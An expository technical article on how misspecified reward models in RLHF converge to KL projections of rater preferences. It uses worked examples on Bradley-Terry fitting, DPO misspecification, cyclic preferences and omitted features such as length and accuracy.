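# What a misspecified reward model learns, and what optimizing it rewards

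## How reward models are trained and how they can be misspecified

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two responses is better. They use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models and other AI systems toward behavior that people can recognize but find hard to specify in advance. The system being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. After fitting the reward model, developers adjust the policy so that its responses score well.

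A reward model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the comparisons. Training still returns a reward function without raising an error, and developers still optimize a policy against it. We therefore need to know what that function represents, given what the raters cared about, and which responses become more probable once a policy is trained to score well on it.

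Reward models are typically based on a statistical model for turning paired comparisons into scores, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one to two seconds long, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. Others then applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a larger "post-training" process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

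### From comparisons to a reward function

Suppose a chatbot answers factual questions, and we describe each answer by its accuracy *a*, which is 1 if every claim is correct and 0 otherwise, and its length *ℓ*, in hundreds of words. Suppose also that the true reward, which measures how good an answer really is, is u = 2a + 0.5ℓ. An accurate answer of 100 words is then worth 2.5, and an inaccurate answer of 300 words is worth 1.5. A rater reads the two answers and picks one, but nobody observes their true rewards.

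The Bradley-Terry model connects the hidden numbers to the visible choice. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. So if the model holds with r = u, raters pick the short accurate answer 73 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding 10 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it doesn't change the best policy either.

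Fitting runs the model backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison in the data, the log loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training searches for parameters that make its average as small as possible. If the current scores put 73 percent on the short accurate answer and the rater picks it, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the other one, the loss is 1.31.

The scoring function is usually a language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). If those features are held fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between two responses. The running example has two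 features, accuracy and length. The short accurate answer differs from the long inaccurate one by +1 in accuracy and −2 in length, and training has to find the weights 2 and 0.5 from many such differences.

What the log loss measures is easiest to see through KL divergence, which expresses in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q it is the sum over outcomes of p·ln(p/q). Say raters choose answer A over answer B 80 percent of the time, and a reward model predicts 60 percent. The divergence of the prediction from the truth is

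0.8·ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092 nats.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so swapping the roles of 80 and 60 gives 0.105 instead of 0.092. The average log loss on this pair is 0.592, which is the KL divergence of 0.092 plus 0.500 from the raters' own inconsistency. No reward model can lower the 0.500. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, minimizing the log loss amounts to minimizing the average KL divergence between the real preference probabilities and the predicted ones.

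### From a reward function to a policy

Developers start from a base policy, usually a language model that already follows instructions, and look for a new policy π that maximizes

(average fitted reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ base policy).

The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

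If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution. Write π₀ for the base policy and s for 1/β. Then the optimum is

πₛ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s·r(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1 for that prompt. To see why, substitute πₛ into the objective. It becomes β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ πₛ), and since KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is π = πₛ. Real training algorithms only approximate this, but the formula makes the effect of optimization easy to read off: each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The number s is the optimization pressure. At s = 0 nothing changes, and as s grows the highest-scoring responses take over.

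From here on, s = 1/β, where β is the weight on the penalty, so a larger s means more optimization pressure. Papers differ in their notation. Lambert also uses β for the penalty weight, as do Rafailov and colleagues, so a large β in their work means weak optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put 1/β in front of the penalty, so their β is the s used here and a large β means strong optimization. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also uses β for the strength of the tilt, while Liu and colleagues write τ for the penalty weight.

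Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training of the policy. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one. N corresponds to s here. Suppose the base policy's answers are either 100 or 300 words long and either accurate or inaccurate, with all four combinations equally likely, and the fitted reward has recovered the true weights.

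| Answer | Reward | Base policy | s = 1 | s = 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | 3.5 | 25% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 68.4% |
| Accurate, short | 2.5 | 25% | 23.7% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Inaccurate, long | 1.5 | 25% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Inaccurate, short | 0.5 | 25% | 3.2% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

At s = 3, long answers make up 95 percent of the output, although a unit of length has only a quarter of the weight of a unit of accuracy. That is fine if readers value the extra words. If they don't, and the 0.5 weight on length is an artifact of fitting, the policy has changed its style almost completely without benefiting readers. With enough optimization pressure, this kind of error can produce overoptimization, where the fitted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

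Best-of-4 looks much like s = 1 in the table, but best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, while the KL-regularized policy depends on the size of every gap between scores. Stretching or squeezing the scores therefore leaves the best-of-N output unchanged. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies a special case where the two methods agree exactly, which occurs when the cumulative distribution of the reward under the base policy is a suitably shifted exponential curve.

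Papers often report that best-of-N moves the policy by ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outcomes, the real divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the table, best-of-4 moves the policy by 0.59 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula is accurate when N is modest and each response is very improbable, as is often the case for long texts.

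### Where misspecification comes from

So far the reward model has received both length and accuracy, and raters have chosen exactly as Bradley and Terry assumed. If the reward model receives only length, it must give equal scores to an accurate and an inaccurate answer of 100 words. It therefore predicts an even split between them, although raters in the example pick the accurate one 88 percent of the time. Accuracy is then an omitted feature, meaning that it affects people's preferences but the reward model cannot represent it. Large networks rarely lack a feature this basic, but checking a claim can take knowledge that the network does not have, and a score built from its internal features cannot reflect information those features do not contain. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Why DPO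 is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when the policy cannot express the true reward, the outcome generally depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

A reward model can also include every relevant feature but make a wrong assumption about how people choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four conditions that the Bradley-Terry model assumes: preferences are transitive, a single score for each response determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, and choices are independent across pairs, with no effects of individual annotators. It adds that real data often violate these conditions. The model also assumes that a logistic curve converts the difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and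 Ton, 2024) derives this curve by supposing that each rater misjudges the two responses and that the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. Gaussian errors lead instead to the curve in Thurstone's 1927 model.

Careless mistakes by raters can produce preferences that a Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people slip at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is. Such raters choose the worse response in at least 5 percent of comparisons. Given three answers of clearly descending quality, A, B and C, they would prefer A to B, B to C and A to C each 95 percent of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the data only if each response has a positive number and the odds for each pair are the ratio of the two numbers.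 Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C at 19 to 1, A has to beat C at 361 to 1, or 99.7 percent of the time, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. Christiano and colleagues handled this by including the 10 percent chance of a random answer in their model.

It is less clear how much harm a wrong assumption about choice does. Most of the direct evidence comes from a related problem, inferring rewards from people's actions instead of their comparisons. In simulated decision problems, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy but rational behavior hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, if a shortsighted person walks to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away, an algorithm that assumes foresight infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan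 (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They construct tiny adversarial departures from the assumed behavior that ruin the inferred reward, but they also show that under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

Comparisons can also depend on hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define as anything that affects the comparisons without being an input to the reward model. This includes who the rater is and what instruction the rater was following. For example, one well-known public dataset mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. The paper's motivating case is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about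 the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, including to the students who need it.

In the running example, let half the raters be novices who value each extra hundred words at +1, and half be experts who value them at −1, with accuracy worth 2 to everyone. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Pool their choices, though, and the model fails:

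- Between two accurate answers of different lengths, the groups cancel and the split is 50–50, which implies a reward gap of 0.
- Between an accurate and an inaccurate answer of the same length, 88 percent choose the accurate one, which implies a gap of 2.
- Between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, 98 percent of experts but only 50 percent of novices choose the accurate one. The pooled figure is 74 percent, a gap of about 1.05, where the other two comparisons require 2.

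A more capable network would not help, because the text of an answer does not reveal who is judging it. These sources overlap. Siththaranjan and colleagues count human irrationality as hidden context, along with anything else that a rater can observe and the reward model cannot. Distinguishing the sources is still useful, since an omitted feature calls for a better model of responses, a wrong choice assumption calls for a better model of people, and hidden context calls for information that the dataset may never have recorded.

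Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling noise. With 100 comparisons of the original pair, the observed share choosing the short accurate answer will typically miss the true 73 percent by about 4 points, and with 10,000 comparisons by about 0.4. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in a neural reward model's predicted preferences also shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the best fit. More comparisons do not remove the error in the example of novices and experts above, or in the example of careless raters. They only give a more precise estimate of the misspecified model's pseudo-true parameter, the value at which its predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real preferences.

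## The limit of training when no reward function fits

A classical theorem of statistics establishes that a misspecified model converges to its pseudo-true parameter. For example, suppose every answer a chatbot gives is between 190 and 210 words long, with an average of 200, and someone fits an exponential distribution, which has one parameter, to the lengths. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that maximum likelihood (choosing the parameter that makes the observed data most probable) sets the mean of the distribution equal to the mean of the sample. The fit therefore gets the average length right, but it also implies that 5 percent of answers exceed 600 words, and a larger sample won't correct that.

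### The classical theorem

As the number of independent observations grows, the average log-likelihood at each parameter value approaches its expected value, by the law of large numbers. This expected value is a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so the parameter with the highest likelihood approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence. Peter Huber proved convergence under very general conditions in 1967, and White (1982) emphasized the KL interpretation in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. The theorem applies to reward models because minimizing the log loss on comparisons is a case of maximum likelihood.

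The result requires that the observations be independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the likelihood be well behaved as the parameter varies, and that the KL divergence have a unique minimum. Reward modeling can violate these conditions. If developers keep adding comparisons between responses from newer policies, the distribution shifts and the limit changes too. If raters always choose the accurate answer, the log loss keeps falling as the weight on accuracy grows, so no finite weight minimizes it.

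A logistic model fitted to perfectly consistent raters may not recover the true parameter, even when its loss has a minimum. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner who sees samples from a distribution and preferences that depend on the same unknown parameter. If the preferences are noiseless but the learner assumes logistic noise, the usual regularity conditions no longer guarantee convergence to the true parameter. The paper gives an extra condition that restores the guarantee and shows that Gaussian and Laplace distributions satisfy it when the reward is the log-probability.

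White writes in the abstract that the limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". A wrong model can still get some quantities right, as the exponential fit does with the mean. White also shows that the standard significance tests become invalid. A corrected formula for the spread of the estimate, which *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) calls Huber's "sandwich covariance", gives valid error bars. But those error bars show how far the estimate may be from the pseudo-true parameter, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". They shrink toward zero as data accumulate, however far that parameter is from what the developer wanted.

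Bayesian methods have the same limit. A Bayesian keeps a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, and updates it with each observation. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under a wrong model the posterior still becomes confined to a particular set of parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a broad class of models that the posterior concentrates near the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A developer who takes a narrow posterior as evidence that the reward function is right would therefore grow more and more certain of a wrong one.

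When several parameters tie for the smallest divergence, the posterior may never settle, as Berk showed by example. For example, raters might split evenly between responses A and B while the Bayesian considers only two reward functions, one predicting that A wins 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Both are equally wrong. Each vote for A triples the odds on the 75 percent prediction, and each vote for B divides them by three. After 100 votes, one side typically leads by about 10, which gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. The lead will keep switching sides as votes come in, so the Bayesian will swing between near-certainty in one wrong answer and near-certainty in the other.

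### The version for comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues extend the theorem to preference data by separating the comparison distribution from the preference probability ω. The comparison distribution is how often each pair of responses appears for each prompt, regardless of which response wins. The preference probability is how often raters choose y when the pair is y and y′. The log loss on each pair is the raters' inconsistency plus a KL divergence, so the loss over the whole dataset is a constant plus the average KL divergence, weighted by the comparison distribution. Training ends at the KL projection of the real preferences, which is the closest set of preferences that the reward model can express.

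The weights matter because a pair that never appears in the data contributes nothing to the loss. Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the theorem guarantees correct predictions only for pairs that raters compare.

Pukdee and colleagues also relate the Bradley-Terry model to the way a dataset was made. If the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt, the model fits exactly, and the reward of a response is

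r(y) = ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of seeing y as the chosen and as the rejected response. The converse is weaker. Any Bradley-Terry preferences could have come from some dataset with independent responses, although the actual dataset may look different.

Developers can satisfy this condition by design, for instance by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. Suppose the strong model is accurate 90 percent of the time and the weak one 50 percent. The fitted reward is then higher for an accurate response than for an inaccurate one by ln(0.9/0.5) − ln(0.1/0.5) = ln 9, or about 2.2, regardless of how much readers value accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model fits this dataset perfectly, and the reward measures how the two generators differ. Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues point out that editing a rejected response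 to produce the chosen one strongly violates independence and may leave the model misspecified. They add that independence is hard to test in data as high-dimensional as text.

### What the fit matches

The minimum of the loss has a property that determines most of what a misspecified reward model learns. Take a linear reward model with weights w, and let d be the difference in features between y and y′, so that the model predicts p = σ(w·d). The pair's expected loss is −ω ln p − (1 − ω) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the reward gap w·d is p − ω. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weights is (p − ω)·d. At the minimum this averages to zero over the compared pairs:

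average of (ω − p) · d = 0.

Each feature has one such equation. *Nonasymptotic Laplace approximation under model misspecification* (2020) gives the same condition for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

Length illustrates what the equation means. In the data, chosen answers are longer than rejected ones by the average of (2ω − 1)·d. If simulated raters chose according to the reward model's predictions instead, the difference would be the average of (2p − 1)·d. The equation makes these two averages equal, so the fitted model reproduces exactly how much longer chosen answers are on average. The same is true of accuracy and every other feature the model has.

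A trained reward model need not match the preference data on patterns that its features don't capture. For example, a model with separate weights for accuracy and length reproduces the overall length advantage of chosen answers. But because it has no feature for the combination of accuracy and length, it can overstate that advantage among accurate answers and understate it among inaccurate ones.

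If the reward model can give every response its own score, each response acts as a feature, and the equations require the number of comparisons each response wins to equal the number the model predicts. In the example of the careless raters, who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 95 percent of the time each, no set of scores fits all three pairs. If raters see each pair equally often, A wins an average of 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90 times for every two comparisons, one with B and one with C. By symmetry the scores are x, 0 and −x, so x must solve σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.90, which gives x ≈ 2.31. The model then predicts 91 percent for A over B, 91 percent for B over C, and 99 percent for A over C. Its errors form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 4 percentage points more often than predicted. Each response gains as many wins from one error as it loses from another, so its total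 matches the prediction.

Pukdee and colleagues used such cycles to test the theorem on synthetic data. They used a small neural network to score 16 items between −1 and 1, then generated preferences from those scores under the Bradley-Terry model. They made a second version by adding cycles, shifting the same amount of probability mass toward A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. These preferences no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model, but each item's total wins are unchanged, so the projection should still return the original scores. They trained a network with the same architecture on each version and averaged the results over five runs.

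| Comparisons | Error in scores, original data | Error in scores, with cycles | Error in probabilities, original data | Error in probabilities, with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 points | 10.0 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
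| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approach the same target in both versions, and at the largest sample they differ by no more than the noise. The predicted probabilities stay much further from the truth when the data contain cycles. That error was still falling at 131,072 comparisons, so we don't know where it levels off. The experiment confirms the mechanism in a constructed case with a known answer, but it does not measure how large the cycles in real preferences are.

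### Dependence on which pairs raters compare

A reward function that fits every pair minimizes the KL divergence on all of them, so the comparison distribution affects only how quickly training finds it. When no such function exists, the comparison distribution determines which pairs the learned function fits poorly. In the example of the careless raters, the preferences are the same in every row below and only the mix of pairs changes.

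| Pairs in the data | Fitted gap between A and B | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% |
| All three equally often | 2.31 | 91% | 99% |
| Almost only A–C | 1.47 | 81% | 95% |

The fitted gap doubles from the bottom row to the top one. Since the optimized policy depends on s times the reward, doubling every gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling the optimization pressure s. A value of s that works well with one dataset could therefore be far too strong with another from the same raters.

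Developers often train a reward model on one mix of comparisons and apply it to another. Pukdee and colleagues measure this mismatch with a quantity they call connectivity. It is the smallest possible ratio of how much two reward functions' predicted gaps differ on the training pairs to how much they differ on the test pairs. If connectivity is near zero, two functions can predict almost the same gaps on the training pairs but very different gaps on the test pairs.

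Researchers trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four models on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 74.0 percent for the model trained on HH-RLHF, 74.8 for PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4 for SHP and 82.2 for UltraFeedback itself. Connectivity, in units of 10⁻⁴, was 3.3, 0.85, 15.1 and 9.0 in the same order. It was higher for SHP and UltraFeedback than for the two safety-oriented datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but within each pair the dataset with lower connectivity produced the more accurate model. The researchers attribute UltraFeedback's lead to larger reward gaps. However, the datasets also differ in prompts and raters, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the accuracy differences, and the test labels came from another reward model.

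### DPO as a projection onto what the policy can express

A limited policy can do more damage than a change of scale. DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons, and it gets its reward function by inverting the formula for the optimal policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant.

Every policy thus corresponds to a reward function. An unrestricted reward function has one free number for each prompt and response, while a policy has only as many degrees of freedom as parameters, so the reward functions that a language model can express this way form a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all reward functions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that DPO projects the true reward onto that surface, weighting the KL divergence for each pair of responses by the number of times the pair appears in the data.

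Its main example has three responses, called good, best and worst, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The base policy gives each a probability of one third, for an average reward of 2. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its fitted rewards for good, best and worst therefore always have the form (α, −α, 0), where α = βθ, so any α that ranks the good response above the worst also ranks the best response below the worst.

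Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the good response and the worst one. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets α to 1, and the fitted rewards are 1 for good, −1 for best and 0 for worst, which ranks the best response last. Raters prefer the best response to the good one 73 percent of the time, but the fitted rewards predict 12 percent. With s = 1, the policy produces the good response with probability 67 percent, the worst with 24 percent and the best with 9 percent. The average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

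| Comparisons in the data | Fitted reward: good | Fitted reward: best | Fitted reward: worst | Average true reward, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only good–worst | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Almost only good–best | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Almost only best–worst | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |

In this example, the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the supply of comparisons is unlimited, the base policy covers every response well, and the optimizer finds the true minimum. The reversal comes entirely from an uneven mix of pairs and a policy with too few parameters. Solving the first-order condition shows that α turns positive once the good–worst pair appears more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, so the mix doesn't have to be extreme.

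Reinforcement learning on the true reward would do better with the same one-parameter policy. At s = 1 it reaches an average reward of about 2.42, and it can never end up below the base policy, because staying at the base policy is always an option. DPO reaches a higher reward in the last row, 2.75, only because it moves further from the base policy than the KL penalty justifies. The paper uses this contrast to argue for two-stage RLHF over DPO. The argument assumes that the separate reward model has learned the true reward. If that model is also misspecified, it learns only a projection of the true reward, and reinforcement learning is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy on the true reward.

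The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number, which is added to its fitted reward during training and discarded afterward. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that a policy near the base policy could not respond to. In the example, this means adding the same amount to the good and the best response. With an extra 1.5 for both, α = −0.5 reproduces every true gap, so AuxDPO finds α = −0.5 regardless of which pairs dominate. The resulting policy has an average reward of 2.20 at s = 1. This is below 2.42 because AuxDPO uses an approximation that becomes exact only when the penalty β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point.

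The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO on three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, with training data from either the benchmark itself or UltraFeedback. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, its accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 percent with DPO and to 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro itself, its accuracy was 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. IPO, another variant of DPO, did slightly better than AuxDPO in one of the twelve combinations.

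The advantage over DPO was especially clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, where misspecification should be worst according to the theory. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because nobody knows the true reward for these benchmarks and the extra numbers might also help in other ways, such as by reducing the effect of mislabeled comparisons.

### Raters who notice some differences more than others

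In the DPO example some reward function fits the raters perfectly and the policy cannot express it. Raters' limited attention can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's log-odds of choosing one response over another as

default + attention × true reward gap,

where the default covers effects such as the order of presentation, and attention varies from pair to pair. A 50–50 split can then mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters rarely notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap.

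When there are no defaults, attention that is the same for every pair only rescales the reward. If attention varies across pairs, the log-odds generally don't sum to zero around a cycle of comparisons. Xing proves that a reward function can represent the preferences exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Otherwise, the fit discards the cyclic part of the log-odds. For preferences close to 50–50, the fit is approximately a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds onto differences between scores.

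Discarding the cycles can change the ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B and A to C by small margins and B to C by a large one, with log-odds in the ratio 1:1:5. This could happen if B and C were nearly identical except for an obvious error in C, while A was so different that comparing it with either took real work. At one of the strengths Xing considers, raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time.

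In every pair, most raters prefer the better response. But when all pairs are equally common, A wins an average of 1.20 of every two comparisons and B wins 1.28. The fitted model must reproduce these totals, and a response's predicted wins rise with its score, so B must score higher than A. The Borda count, a voting rule that adds up pairwise wins, gives the same ranking. Solving the equations gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that raters choose A over B 47 percent of the time, though the actual rate is 60 percent. A policy optimized hard enough against this reward would almost always return B, the second-best response.

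There is some evidence that attention varies this much. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Accuracy rose with the size of the difference, at a rate that varied by a factor of six between participants. But judging angles is a perceptual task, and this variation may reflect eyesight or effort as much as attention.

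Xing also looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the squared log-odds, compared with 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008) and 31 percent in the three-response example. The best set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correction for noise, so a single score per model summarizes these votes well, though not perfectly. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence for cycles to p = 0.06, and pooling votes across different people and prompts can create cycles without any lapse of attention. Cycles between individual responses to the same prompt, which this analysis does not measure, could be larger.

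The fitted reward can be wrong even when the comparisons contain no cycles. If raters favor a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores include the bias. Xing shows that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults, because for any reward function, some pattern of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

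### What changes for neural networks

For a linear reward model the log loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The pseudo-true weights are unique as long as the compared pairs vary in every combination of features and raters are not perfectly consistent. Neither convexity nor uniqueness is guaranteed for neural networks. The reward functions they can express form a curved set, and a curve, unlike a straight line, can have several points equally nearest to a given point. *The Statistical Compass* therefore defines a pseudo-true parameter as any minimizer of the KL divergence.

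Pukdee and colleagues show that if the network can represent the real preferences, every minimizer of the loss predicts them correctly on the pairs in the data, so for those pairs it doesn't matter which one training finds. If the network can't represent them, two networks with equally low loss can predict different preferences, even on pairs that raters compared many times. Training may also stop at a local minimum that is worse than the best available fit. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with different reward functions, and ensembles of reward models use such disagreements.

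The first-order condition still holds in a modified form. Wherever the gradient of the loss is zero, the errors ω − p average to zero when multiplied by the gradient of the reward gap with respect to each parameter. For the linear final layer, these gradients are the differences in the network's internal features between the two responses. A fully trained reward model therefore still reproduces the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on each of these features. But the network learned the features during training, and they may not correspond to anything a person would recognize as accuracy or length.

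## Which features the fitted reward keeps, absorbs and drops

A reward model can match the comparison data on every feature it includes and still give those features the wrong weights, because raters also respond to features it omits. Included features that correlate with an omitted one absorb part of its influence. The rest of that influence makes the raters look noisier than they are, which shrinks the weights on the included features.

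### How kept features absorb an omitted one

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with true reward u = w·x + v·z, and the reward model receives feature x but not feature z. For a pair of responses, let d be the difference in x and e the difference in z. Raters choose the first response with probability σ(w·d + v·e), while the reward model predicts σ(b·d) for some fitted weight b. When reward gaps are small, σ(t) is close to the straight line 1/2 + t/4, and the first-order condition from the previous section becomes

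average of (w·d + v·e − b·d) · d = 0.

Solving for b gives

b = w + v·γ, where γ = average(d·e) / average(d²).

The number γ is the slope from regressing e on d across the compared pairs. It measures how much the omitted feature changes, on average, when the kept feature changes by one unit. The fitted weight is therefore the kept feature's own weight plus γ times the omitted feature's weight.

Suppose raters mildly dislike long answers, so that length has a true weight of −0.2, and care much more about accuracy, which has a weight of 1. Both features are scaled so that their differences within pairs have a variance of 1. Longer answers also tend to be more accurate in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two differences. If the reward model receives only length, its fitted weight is −0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = +0.3, so it rewards longer answers even though raters dislike them.

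The straight-line approximation is slightly off here because gaps this large reach the curved part of the logistic function. If the differences are normally distributed, the exact fitted weight is about +0.26.

The correlation belongs to the comparison data, so the same raters can produce quite different reward models:

| Correlation of length and accuracy within pairs | Fitted weight on length |
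|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 |

The fitted coefficient of +0.3 is correct for prediction. Someone who knew only the lengths of two answers from this dataset should predict that the longer one is better, since it is probably more accurate. But if a policy pads an answer without making it more accurate, the true reward falls by 0.2 for each added unit of length, while the fitted reward rises by 0.3.

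With several kept features, γ becomes the set of coefficients from regressing the omitted feature on all of them together. Suppose the reward model also receives the number of citations, which raters don't value in itself, and that citations have a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and 0.3 with length. The regression coefficients are then 0.35 for length and 0.49 for citations, so the fitted weights are +0.15 on length and +0.49 on citations. Including citations halves the fitted weight on length, but the model now rewards citations too.

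*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry reward models have difficulty learning whether a mathematical answer is correct, which requires symbolic checking, and instead rely on how detailed the solution is.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) deliberately removed a feature from the input to reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. When the reward model received everything the preferences depended on, the resulting policy succeeded 97 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the positions of the food particles, success fell to 4 percent. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that have no bearing on the true reward. The robot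 brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

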